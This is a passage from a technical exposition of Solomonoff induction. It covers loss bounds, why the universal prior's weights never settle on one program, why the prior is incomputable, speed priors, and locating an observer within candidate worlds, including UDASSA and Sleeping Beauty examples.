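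The proof starts from the regret bound. Averaged over sequences from μ, the agent's regret relative to μ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in natural logarithms. This average is the sum of the relative entropies at each step, where relative entropy is the extra log loss one expects from using ξ's probabilities when μ's are correct. The relative entropy at each step is at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the squared errors can't sum to more than the regret bound.

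Papers differ by a factor of two in how they count the error. Hutter sums over both values of the next bit, as above. If the agent's two probabilities sum to one, the errors in the probabilities of a 1 and a 0 are equal, so counting only the error for a 1 halves the bound. For a weight of $2^{-10}$, the two bounds are 6.93 and 3.47. The expected number of steps on which the probability of a 1 is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most $3.47/0.1^2 = 347$. The chance of more than 34,700 such steps is below 1 per cent.

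These results hold on average, and a single sequence can do much worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013), which studies what holds with high probability, uses a class of two hypotheses in one of its proofs: a fair coin, which is the true source, and "always 1". If they have equal weights, Solomonoff's bound is ln 2, or 0.69. But about once in a million cases, the coin will start with twenty 1s, and the agent will become almost certain of "always 1". The squared errors over those twenty steps sum to nearly 9. If a 0 then comes up, the agent loses 21 bits on that toss. Its total regret relative to the coin is still exactly 1 bit, because it lost 19 bits fewer than the coin during the run of 1s.

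Solomonoff's theorem also requires the true source to be in the class, which the regret bound did not. If it is, the agent's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this requirement a "grain of truth" and stresses that the source need not be stationary, so the future may differ from the past. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so their class must contain a correct hypothesis about the agent and its surroundings together. This is hard to arrange when the surroundings include other agents making the same kind of prediction.

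For the universal prior, the true source μ may be any computable probability measure. Its weight is roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the right-hand side becomes *K*(μ) ln 2, plus a constant under some definitions of the prior. Hutter notes that the theorem still holds even though the prior is only a semimeasure, as long as the true source never stops producing bits.

Hutter shows that even if the truth is outside the class, the bound grows only by *c* when some hypothesis in the class stays within a total relative entropy of *c* from the truth. A coin whose bias is an incomputable number is a harder case, since any computable bias is slightly wrong and the error accumulates over many tosses. An agent can use finer approximations to the bias as the data grow, but these take longer to specify. So for mixtures over a continuous range of biases, the bound on the expected regret grows like half the logarithm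 of the number of tosses, a term that reaches about 10 bits after a million tosses.

Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter asked whether the universal prior's predictions converge on every individual sequence that is random with respect to μ, meaning it passes every computable test. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, report that they need not, because on some of these sequences the predictions keep oscillating around the true probabilities.

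### Losses other than log loss

An agent that acts on a forecast usually cares about a loss other than log loss. In Hutter's example, taking an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while wearing sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. An agent that minimises its expected loss should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8, even when rain is less likely than sun.

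Hutter proved a bound for every loss function with values between 0 and 1. Let $L_\mu$ be the total expected loss of an informed predictor, which knows the true source and chooses the best action at each step, and let $L_\xi$ be the total expected loss of an agent that does the same using the mixture. Then

$$L_\xi - L_\mu \;\le\; 2D + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D}, \qquad D \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where *D* is the expected regret in log loss from the previous proof. For weights of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the excess thus grows roughly as the square root of the informed predictor's loss times the complexity of the truth. An earlier form of this result, for counting wrong bits, appears in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

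For a true source with a weight of $2^{-10}$, *D* is at most 6.93. If the informed predictor loses 10,000, the agent loses at most about 540 more, or 5.4 per cent. If the informed predictor loses a million, the excess is at most about 5,280, or half a per cent. If the informed predictor loses nothing, only the term 2*D* = 13.9 remains. For the deterministic program above, the general theorem therefore allows 13 errors, compared with ten under the direct argument.

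The theorem requires the truth to be in the class, and it holds only on average over the sequences that the truth produces. A rival approach, prediction with expert advice, combines the forecasts of a fixed set of predictors, and its bounds hold on every sequence without any assumption about the source. These bounds have much the same form as Hutter's, with an excess that grows as the square root of the product of the best expert's loss and the logarithm of the number of experts. However, they compare the agent only with the experts in the set, while Hutter's theorem compares it with the best possible predictor. The log-loss result partly avoids the choice between the two approaches, since it holds on every sequence and also implies Solomonoff's theorem if the truth is in the class.

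The bound contains a square root because it has to hold for any bounded loss function. Hutter constructs classes of slightly biased coins on which every deterministic predictor, Bayesian or not, makes at least half as many excess errors as his bound on wrong guesses permits. For some losses the excess stays finite, including log loss, where it equals *D*, and the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The excess number of wrong guesses is also finite if the true probabilities always stay at least some fixed distance from one half, because the agent's guess then differs from the informed one only when its probability is off by at least that distance.

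Hutter applies the bound to a betting game in which a dealer has two dice. One has two black faces and four white, and the other has four black and two white. The dealer chooses between them by a hidden rule, for example using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of pi is a 7. The agent stakes $3 on a colour in each round and gets back $5 if it is right. Somebody who knew the rule would be right two thirds of the time and gain a third of a dollar per round on average. An agent using the universal prior is guaranteed a positive expected profit after about 330 × ln 2 × *K*(μ) rounds. For a rule with a complexity of 10 bits, that is about 2,300 rounds, though the agent may be ahead much sooner. The number is large because the average gain is small compared with the $5 difference between a right and a wrong bet, so the agent learns little about the rule from each round.

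### When the errors come and what they cost

A bound on the total number of errors doesn't limit when they happen, so the agent could make them all early or make the last one after a trillion correct predictions. Suppose "always 0" has a weight of $2^{-5}$ and a program that prints a trillion 0s and then switches to 1s has a weight of $2^{-10}$. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the agent gives odds of 32 to 1 against a switch throughout the trillion bits. When the switch comes, the agent loses about 5 bits, which is within the 10-bit bound set by the switching program's weight. The trillion 0s were no evidence against the switch, because both hypotheses predicted them.

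For simple kinds of data, such as repeated draws from the same urn, we can say how accurate a predictor will typically be after *n* observations. Chernov and colleagues explain that the universal prior is too broad to allow useful statements about its accuracy at particular moments. Its predictions vary irregularly even during a run of 1s. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after *n* of them, the prior's probability that the next bit is a 0 is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor. The agent therefore considers a 0 more likely after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify 1,000,000. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum over all *n* is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter add that someone who has lost count of the observations would average over several values of *n*, which smooths out the peaks.

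What the agent has already seen can improve the guarantee. Chernov and colleagues proved that after *n* observations *x*, the expected squared errors still to come sum to at most

$$\bigl(K(\mu\mid x)+K(n)\bigr)\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where *K*(μ | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ when it has *x* as an extra input. Suppose each observation is a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour, and the source repeats one patternless picture for ever. Specifying the source takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. After one picture, a short program can specify the rest by copying it, and the new bound falls to a constant. If the future has little to do with the past, by contrast, *K*(μ | *x*) stays almost as large as *K*(μ).

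The agent can't use this bound to find out whether its errors are over, because it would need to know μ, and even then it couldn't compute the complexities. An agent that has made nine errors can't conclude that it has at most one left, because it doesn't know that the true program has a weight of $2^{-10}$.

The count also treats every error alike. In the example of the corridor and the fire door, nine wrong guesses about specks of noise do no harm, while the tenth may trap somebody. Hutter's theorem does allow errors to differ in cost, but only after dividing all losses by the largest possible one, *C*. In the original units, the bound on the excess becomes

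$$2CD + 2\sqrt{C L_\mu D}$$

With *D* = 6.93, this permits an excess loss of almost fourteen times the worst possible single loss, even if an informed agent would have lost nothing. Hutter also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect what it observes next. Closing a fire door does affect what the agent observes next, and it is harder to compare the agent with an informed one when a single early action can have lasting effects.

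## Why the weights never settle on one program

An agent can keep its total loss below 10 bits without ever finding out which program produces its observations. Many programs fit any finite record, and some of them will produce identical output forever. If the source is random, a false hypothesis can also keep its weight forever, provided its predictions approach the true ones fast enough. Nobody can calculate the weights exactly, and an agent that estimates them cannot know how far off its estimates are.

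### Programs with the same output

Suppose an agent has seen only zeros, and three programs fit the record. A 5-bit program prints zeros for ever. A 7-bit program also prints zeros for ever but reaches them by another route, for example by subtracting 1 from 1 at every step. A 9-bit program prints a hundred zeros and then switches to ones. Their starting weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/512, so the odds are 16 to 4 to 1. If we ignore all other programs, the rescaled weights are:

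| Program | Up to bit 100 | If bit 101 is a 0 | If bit 101 is a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits, zeros for ever | 16/21 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 7 bits, zeros for ever | 4/21 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 9 bits, switches to ones | 1/21 | 0 | 1 |

The first hundred zeros don't change the odds, because all three programs predicted every one of them. Just before bit 101, the agent gives another 0 a probability of 20/21. A 0 eliminates the 9-bit program, and the odds between the other two stay at 4 to 1 however many zeros follow. If bit 101 is a 1 instead, the agent's log loss on that bit is log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, and only the 9-bit program remains.

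The 9-bit program ends up alone only because the example leaves out its variants. On a universal machine, every program *p* has infinitely many. For example, we can add a routine to the start of *p* that computes some number *n* and ignores the result. This adds a fixed number of bits *c*, plus *K*(*n*) bits to specify *n*, so together these variants have $2^{-c}\sum_n 2^{-K(n)}$ times the weight of *p*. No observation can change that ratio, so the share of *p* can never exceed a fixed limit below 1, just as the 5-bit program never gets beyond 4/5. Other variants of a physics program add physical detail too fine for the camera to register, and they also print the same frames.

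Learning theorists therefore don't require a learner to identify the one true program. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, describe a learner who watches a black box print a computable sequence and guesses the program inside. Any program that prints the sequence counts as correct. The learner succeeds strongly if its guesses settle on one such program, and weakly if every guess from some point on prints the right sequence, even if the guesses keep changing forever. In one of their examples, the box prints about thirty binary digits of pi. It might be computing pi or the fraction 47627751/15160384, which starts with the same digits. The learner can tell pi from the fraction by seeing more digits, but no number of digits will distinguish two programs that both compute pi.

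An agent with unlimited computing power could adopt the shortest program that fits its observations. Only finitely many programs are shorter than the true one, and each of those with the wrong output will eventually print a wrong symbol or stop printing. The agent would therefore settle on the shortest program that prints the right sequence. But its choice among programs with the same output would depend on the reference machine, because the observations fit them all equally well.

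An agent that commits to one program at a time also predicts worse than one that spreads its weights over many. Hutter (2009) compares the two approaches in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, using a list of deterministic hypotheses ordered by complexity. An agent that always follows the simplest surviving hypothesis may eliminate only one with each error, so if the truth is number *m* on the list, it can make *m* − 1 errors. An agent that takes a weighted majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining weight with each error. If the weights are proportional to 1/*i*², it makes at most about 2 log₂ *m* errors. For *m* = 1,024, the limits are 1,023 errors and about 20. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter found a similar exponential gap between the bounds they could prove for random sources.

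### Random sources and likelihood ratios

When the source is random, it matters what we count as one program. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* distinguishes deterministic programs from samplers, which read their code and then use the rest of the input as random numbers. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the input that reproduces the record consists of a sampler's code and about a million further bits. Only the code can keep its weight as the tosses continue, so we compare the weights of codes, or equivalently of the hypotheses $\nu_i$.

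Let μ be the true source and ν a rival. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after observations *x* are

$$\frac{w_\nu(x)}{w_\mu(x)} = \frac{w_\nu}{w_\mu}\cdot\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Each new bit multiplies it by the probability ν gave that bit, divided by the probability μ gave it.

Suppose the source is a fair coin and the rival hypothesis is a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6. Each 1 multiplies the ratio of the rival's weight to the fair coin's by 1.2, and each 0 multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After 500 of each, the ratio has shrunk by a factor of about 700 million. The rival's weight tends to zero, and if all the hypotheses are coins with different fixed biases, the true one ends up with all the weight.

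A rival hypothesis might assign the first toss a probability of 3/4 of landing on 1 and treat all later tosses as fair. If the first toss is a 1, the likelihood ratio becomes 3/2 in the rival's favour and never changes again. An agent that started with equal weights will therefore always give the false hypothesis 60 per cent of the weight. This does not make its later predictions worse, because both hypotheses assign a probability of 1/2 to each outcome of every later toss.

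If μ is true, the likelihood ratio is never expected to rise with the next bit. For the 0.6 coin, the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, a non-negative quantity of this kind converges to a finite limit with probability one. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* applies the theorem to the ratio between the mixture ξ and μ. This ratio never falls below $w_\mu$, so each hypothesis's weight also converges. If a rival's weight has a positive limit, its likelihood ratio must also settle to a positive limit, which is possible only if its predictions approach those of μ. Weight therefore concentrates on hypotheses whose predictions approach those of μ on the sequence that actually occurs.

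No hypothesis has to keep the largest weight permanently. Hutter compares a coin of fixed bias with a rival hypothesis in which the bias changes from toss to toss, converging to the fixed value but forever swinging above and below it. With suitable swings, the odds between the two hypotheses converge to even, but which one is ahead changes infinitely often. Hutter also shows that such rivals cannot in general be grouped with the truth in advance, leaving the agent only to find the right group. Two hypotheses may make identical predictions forever if the first bit is a 1, but describe coins with different biases if it is a 0, so whether the agent can tell them apart depends on that bit.

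For the universal prior, one rival is immune to all data. The universal mixture ξ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and, as Sterkenburg notes, it therefore belongs to the class of hypotheses that it averages. Suppose it is number *k* in the list. Its weight after observations *x* is

$$w_k(x) = \frac{w_k\,\xi(x)}{\xi(x)} = w_k$$

This weight never changes, so no other hypothesis can ever have a weight above 1 − $w_k$. This holds for any source, whether deterministic, random or incomputable.

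### Agreement without identification

Two predictors *merge* if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to zero. Hutter calls this difference the total variation distance. The events include those that depend on the whole infinite future, such as whether every raven that anyone will ever see is black. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that a predictor merges with the true source, with probability one, if it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the source. This condition is called *absolute continuity*. A mixture of probability measures that includes the source satisfies it, because the mixture gives every event at least $w_\mu$ times the source's probability.

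An agent's predictions can therefore come to match those of the true source for the entire future without the agent ever identifying that source. In the example with the first toss, the agent's forecasts are exactly right from the second toss on, but it still gives the wrong hypothesis more weight than the right one.

The theorem doesn't limit how long merging takes. Hutter's example has two hypotheses, "ones for ever" and "*n* ones, then zeros". If the second is true, the agent learns this only after *n* steps, and *n* can be as large as we like.

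Agreement about the next bit is much weaker than merging. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show this with the question of how confident to be that the sun will always rise. Let 0 stand for a sunrise. As *N* grows, *M*(0ᴺ), the universal prior's probability for *N* zeros, falls towards a limit, which is positive because some finite program prints zeros for ever. Given the first *N* zeros, the probability that they continue for ever is at least this limit divided by *M*(0ᴺ), which tends to 1. So an agent that sees only sunrises becomes almost certain that they will never stop.

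Suppose instead that the sunrises occupy only the even positions, and that a black box with no claimed connection to the sun fills the odd ones. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that for some sequences of black-box bits, the agent's probability that the next sunrise fails tends to zero, yet the sum of these probabilities is infinite. The product of the agent's probabilities for all the remaining sunrises, each calculated after seeing the earlier black-box bits, is therefore 0. The agent becomes almost sure of each next sunrise, but the product implies that a failure some day is certain. This doesn't contradict the theorem on merging, which allows exceptions with probability zero. These black-box sequences are incomputable, and every computable probability measure gives the set of them probability zero.

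*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) identifies the individual sequences on which a weaker form of merging is guaranteed for all computable priors that start out close enough to a given one. These are the sequences that pass a particular family of computable statistical tests. The required closeness is stricter than absolute continuity.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* adds a case in which predictions converge but the weight still disappears. It covers statistical models with continuous parameters, where many parameter values may give the same distribution. For each computable model that meets its conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct a single sampler that draws a parameter in ever finer steps and generates data from it. The sampler's probability for any *n* observations is within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, about 5.2, of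 the model's probability for them averaged over its prior. By dominance, the universal prior's total loss on *n* independent observations from a suitable source, measured in natural logarithms, exceeds that of the best parameter value by at most $\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n$, plus a term bounded in probability. The learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters in a regular model, and *m* is a whole number that depends on the model's geometry.

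The theorem bounds the sum over all programs but does not determine which of them carry the weight. Its estimates for the sampler show this in a simple case. For a coin with one unknown bias, λ is 1/2 and *m* is 1. Compared with a program that has the true bias written into its code, the sampler's likelihood falls by a factor of about √*n*, or roughly 1,000 after a million tosses. Its weight therefore tends to zero if some program can compute the true bias. The sampler's predictions do approach the true ones, but too slowly to prevent this, since the squared errors at each toss shrink only like 1/*n* and their sum is infinite.

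### What an algorithm can identify

An ideal agent that considered every coin with a computable bias would eventually give almost all of the weight to the true one. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can match this agent by finding the exact bias in the limit for every sequence that is random with respect to such a coin. Letting the algorithm keep changing its answer forever doesn't help if its answers must explain the data with no more than a fixed amount of misfit.

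Vitányi and Chater proved in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) that an algorithm can identify the source within more restricted classes, if it can work from a suitable list of candidates, such as all coins whose bias is a fraction. Bienvenu and colleagues report that Vitányi and Chater first claimed success for every computable bias and later corrected the claim.

For deterministic sequences, the obstacle is that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that print forever. This is also why the universal prior's probabilities sum to less than one.

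### Putnam's diagonal argument

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor. After *n* bits, of which *k* were ones, it gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next bit is a 1. Putnam's method constructs a sequence that defeats it. The sequence starts with a 0. The rule then gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so the method appends a 1. The probability of another 1 is now 1/2, and the method appends a 0 because ties go to 0 by convention. The probability of a 1 falls to 2/5, so the method appends another 1. Continuing like this produces 010101…, one of the simplest patterns, and Laplace's rule never gives the next bit a probability above one half.

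Every computable predictor has such a diagonal sequence, and incurs at least 1 bit of log loss on each bit of it. Adding the sequence to the predictor's hypotheses lets it learn that sequence, but the new predictor has a diagonal sequence of its own.

Leike and Hutter use the construction to show that the universal prior is incomputable. Suppose *M* were computable. A program could then generate its diagonal sequence *z*, so the hypothesis that predicts *z* would have some positive weight *w*. By dominance, *M* would give the first *t* bits of *z* a probability of at least *w* for every *t*. But by construction, this probability is at most $2^{-t}$. If *w* is $2^{-10}$, the two bounds conflict at the eleventh bit.

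### Why no stage of the calculation certifies its own error

The procedure for approximating *M* runs all programs in parallel and adds up the weights of those that print the observations. In the example with zeros, suppose the procedure has found the programs of 5, 7 and 9 bits, while a 3-bit program has run for a billion steps and printed nothing. After a hundred zeros, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

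The 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, three times the combined weight of the other programs. If it never prints anything, the estimate is correct. If it eventually prints a hundred zeros and a 1, the correct probability is 65/85, or about 76 per cent. No algorithm can decide in every case which will happen.

The probabilities of all strings of the same length sum to at most 1, so *M*(*x*) can't exceed 1 minus the total probability already found for the other strings. This upper bound is valid, but it doesn't converge to *M*(*x*). Some programs stop before they have printed enough bits, and their share of the probability stays in the gap between the upper and lower bounds however long the calculation runs. Leike and Hutter point out that if an algorithm can approximate a true probability measure from below, it can also compute it. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a semimeasure such as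 *M* because some of the probability is missing.

Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof of Leike and Hutter's result that no algorithm can approximate the universal prior's conditional probabilities from below. If one could, we could calculate rising estimates of the probability of another 1 after one 1, two 1s, three 1s and so on, until one of the estimates exceeds one half. This must happen, because the universal prior learns the sequence of all ones. We then append a 0 to that run of ones and start another run. The resulting sequence is computable, but infinitely often the universal prior gives a 1 a probability above one half just before a 0 appears, so it fails to learn the sequence. This contradicts the fact that the universal prior learns every computable sequence.

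The proof relies on estimates that only rise, so one that has passed one half stays above it. Estimates of a limit-computable quantity may move in either direction, so an estimate of 0.9 today is compatible with a true value of 0.1. Leike and Hutter also show that a natural improvement, removing the contributions of all programs that eventually stop printing, makes matters worse, because for some universal machines the remaining sum is not even limit-computable. A halting oracle would not provide a predictor that is universal for its own level either. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal argument also applies to machines with an oracle, and again at every level above that.

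### Neth's dilemma

The two standard objections to the universal prior are that it depends on the reference machine and that it is incomputable. Defenders answer the first by arguing that the priors of different machines converge. By the invariance theorem, any two of these priors dominate each other, so after rescaling they satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition and merge with probability one. Defenders answer the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these answers conflict.

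A usable approximation would have to be a computable probability measure, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences. They then fail the Blackwell–Dubins condition and are not guaranteed to merge. Neth cites a stronger result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, the first gives positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

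A toy case shows how this can happen. One prior gives half its weight to endless zeros and half to a fair coin. Another gives half to an endless alternation of 0 and 1 and half to a fair coin. If the first ten observations are all zeros, the first prior now gives endless zeros a probability of 1,024/1,025. The second has all its weight on the fair coin, because the data have ruled out the alternating sequence. It therefore gives endless zeros a probability of zero and the next 0 a probability of one half. Further zeros bring the first prior's probability for endless zeros closer to 1 but don't change the second prior's probabilities.

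One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that these would all have to rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas the universal prior was supposed to make no assumption beyond computability. An anonymous referee suggested that the approximations are tools for reporting an agent's real probabilities, which come from the universal prior itself. Neth grants that this would remove the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since it can presumably represent and act on only a computable one. Subjective Bayesians have the easiest reply, because they never expected a prior without substantive assumptions and so aren't troubled by the failure of guaranteed agreement.

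Sterkenburg argues that for any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs it before emulating anything else. The predictor then counts as an early approximation to that machine's prior. So the advice to approximate a universal prior rules out no computable predictor unless one also defends a particular machine and way of approximating.

The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations will disagree on ordinary data. The referee's reply works if the universal prior only defines ideal beliefs, but it doesn't work for an agent that has to act on its own calculations. Even the ideal priors converge only in their predictions, not in the odds they give to programs with the same output.

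### The speed prior

A speed prior avoids incomputability by penalising slow programs as well as long ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that divides each program's weight by its running time:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps that *p* takes to print *x*. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A physics program that needs 10³⁰ steps therefore loses about as much weight as it would from 100 additional bits, which is very little compared with the billions of bits that a transcript of the camera feed requires.

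This prior is computable because slow programs can't contribute much. All computations of more than $2^k$ steps together contribute at most $2^{-k}$, and programs longer than *k* bits contribute at most 1/(*k* + 1), since just reading them takes more than *k* steps. Anyone who stops the calculation early therefore knows the largest possible error.

The odds between programs with the same output also start to change. Suppose the 5-bit program takes *n*² steps to print *n* zeros and the 7-bit program takes 10*n*. The odds in favour of the 5-bit program used to be 4 to 1 and are now 40 to *n*. They are even after 40 zeros, and after 10,000 zeros they are 250 to 1 in favour of the 7-bit program. Filan and colleagues prove that programs whose running time grows faster than that of some correct program lose their share of the weight in the limit. Programs whose running times stay in a fixed proportion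 keep constant odds, so the speed prior doesn't single out one program either. Any change in the odds comes from the penalty on running time, since the programs still agree on every observation.

The speed prior's guarantees are weaker than the universal prior's. If a *k*-bit program is correct, the agent's total log loss is at most *k* bits under the universal prior, but at most *k* plus the logarithm of the program's running time under the speed prior. For a 10-bit program that takes *n*² steps, the limit after a million bits of data is about 50 bits instead of 10, and it keeps growing with more data. For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as Hutter's general loss bound, except that *D* grows like the logarithm of the number of observations. The bound covers only sources whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial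 time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they could prove a comparable result only for deterministic sequences.

The speed prior is also impractical to calculate, although it is computable. With the paper's method, calculating it to within a factor of two for a string whose probability is $2^{-10}$ takes more than $2^{4{,}000}$ steps. The time is doubly exponential in the length of the string in general, and exponential for sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's prior is faster to calculate, taking exponential time in general and polynomial time for those sequences.

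No algorithm can approximate the speed prior in polynomial time in general, again by Putnam's argument. If one could, it could also generate the prior's diagonal sequence in polynomial time, where each bit is the opposite of what a predictor based on the approximation guesses. By the loss bound, that predictor would make only logarithmically many errors on the sequence, which contradicts its getting every bit wrong. Filan and colleagues observe that the universal prior and the speed priors each learn every sequence in some class of computational difficulty, and therefore none of them belongs to the class it learns.

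## Locating the agent inside a candidate world

The physics program needs the laws and starting state of its world, plus an address specifying where in that world to read the camera feed. Each bit of the address halves the program's weight, just as each bit of the laws does. The universal prior therefore ranks places within a world as well as worlds, so an agent that uses it has beliefs about where it is. An address is one kind of bridge rule, which translates between the state of a world and an agent's observations. A later section describes a theory that doesn't use bridge rules.

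### What an address costs

As an invented example, suppose the laws and starting state of a world take 300 bits to specify and the camera's address takes 400. The whole program is then 700 bits long and has a weight of $2^{-700}$. The transcript program needs about 239 billion bits for one minute of the feed, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power of roughly 239 billion. The transcript program is shorter only while the record is under about 700 bits, a hundred-thousandth of the first frame.

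A program's weight depends only on its total length, so a world with longer laws can still get more weight if the camera's location is shorter to describe. In a second world with laws of 350 bits, describing the location might take only 340 bits. That program has 690 bits, 10 fewer than the first, so if it prints the same frames, it keeps 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight.

If the world contains random events, the address must also specify the outcomes of those that affect the record. When the camera films a coin toss, the program for heads and the program for tails each need one more bit, so both results get equal weight. The transcript program also has to store the result, so it gains no advantage.

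In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), Hutter argues that a theory of physics is incomplete unless it also specifies where the observer is in the universe, which he calls observer localisation. He represents a theory as a program *q* that generates a universe, and an observer as a second program *s* that reads this universe and outputs the observer's experience. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he selects the one with the smallest total length, Length(*q*) + Length(*s*).

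Without the second term, the shortest theory would be useless. Writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, ... in one endless row produces a string that contains every finite string, including any finite record of our universe. But the number giving the record's position would be as long as the record itself. A program that runs all other programs in turn does much better. Its address has to specify *q* and then apply *s*, which moves the bits of *q* from the laws to the address and makes the total only a fixed number of bits longer than before. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents Hutter's method as the remedy for a "fatal flaw" of multiverse theories, their lack of predictive power.

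An agent's address within a single universe can be short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from a list ordered by date of creation. Choosing the Earth among eight planets takes another 3 bits, and choosing one person among seven billion takes 33, which makes 111 in total. He guesses that a program for gravity and the standard model of particle physics would take about 20,000 bytes if written naively, and perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, at its shortest. He concludes that physicists lose very little by accepting a huge universe in which we occupy a random spot, if its laws predict better.

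Hutter's estimate of 111 bits assumes a program that can already recognise stars, planets and people in the raw state of a simulated universe. It leaves out the routines for recognising them, which are also part of the address and whose length nobody knows.

### UDASSA

Hutter keeps only the shortest program. An older proposal by Wei Dai, called UDASSA, keeps all of the programs and applies the prior to one moment of experience at a time. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption".

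An observer-moment is a stretch of one observer's experience too brief for the observer to notice any change. Under the self-selection assumption, you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal prior. You encode an observer-moment as a string of bits, for instance from a detailed scan of a brain, and its weight is the universal prior's probability for that string. Most of the literature calls this weight the observer-moment's measure.

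Finney (2005) stated the principle in *UD + ASSA*: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admitted that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and proposed comparing only objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. His *Summary of UDASSA* presents the assumption as an extension of a principle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied it to whole observers. Paul Christiano apparently reached the same idea independently in April 2011 and credited Dai after Dai pointed out the earlier version, according to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*.

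Finney also assumed that nothing exists except patterns of information. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written the most detailed critique of UDASSA, thinks the proposal does not need this assumption. Anyone who uses the universal prior to predict their own observations already needs a probability for each way a world could produce those observations, including each place in that world where they could occur.

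The usual procedure assigns a probability to each world, then divides that probability equally among the observers in the world who might be you. The second step fails in an infinite world, because equal shares for infinitely many observers add up either to zero or to infinity. UDASSA omits this step. The weights of all addresses sum to at most one, so the total stays finite even if an infinite world contains infinitely many copies of you.

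### Copies and easily described places

Finney imagines infinitely many reference machines, each running a random program. The weight of an observer-moment is the fraction of them that print it. If the world contains a second, identical observer at another 400-bit address, more machines print the same string, and the weight doubles from $2^{-700}$ to $2^{-699}$. If the second observer were harder to find, with a 410-bit address, it would raise the weight by only about a thousandth.

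In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the probability of heads can depend on a one-bit difference in address length. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, and after tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she must assign a probability to heads. If the addresses of the three possible wakings are equally long, heads gets 1/3. If instead one bit specifies the toss and, after tails, a second bit specifies the day, each tails waking has half the weight of the heads waking, and heads gets 1/2. Rice's page gives both calculations and leaves open which is right.

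Differences in address length also explain how UDASSA copes with infinitely many observers. Imagine an endless row of numbered rooms, each containing a person with exactly your experience, and suppose the address has to give the room number. A simple self-delimiting code writes a number with *k* binary digits by putting *k* − 1 zeros in front of it, which takes 2*k* − 1 bits:

| Room | Code | Bits | Share of the weight |
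|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 0001010 | 7 | 1/128 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 zeros, then 20 digits | 39 | about 1 in 550 billion |

The rooms' shares of the weight sum to one. The rooms after the first 1,048,575 together have less than a millionth of it, so an infinite row gets hardly more weight than a row of a million rooms.

A drawback is that people with identical experiences get very different weights. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism" and tests it with a bet. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. With the code above, the odds are 4 to 1 that you are in room 1. You should then accept a bet that pays you $30 in room 1 and costs you $70 in room 2, since it is worth $10 on average. But if you accept it at both wakings, you lose $40 in total each time the experiment runs. Carlsmith doubts that anyone who accepted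 the odds would really expect to walk out of room 1 four times out of five.

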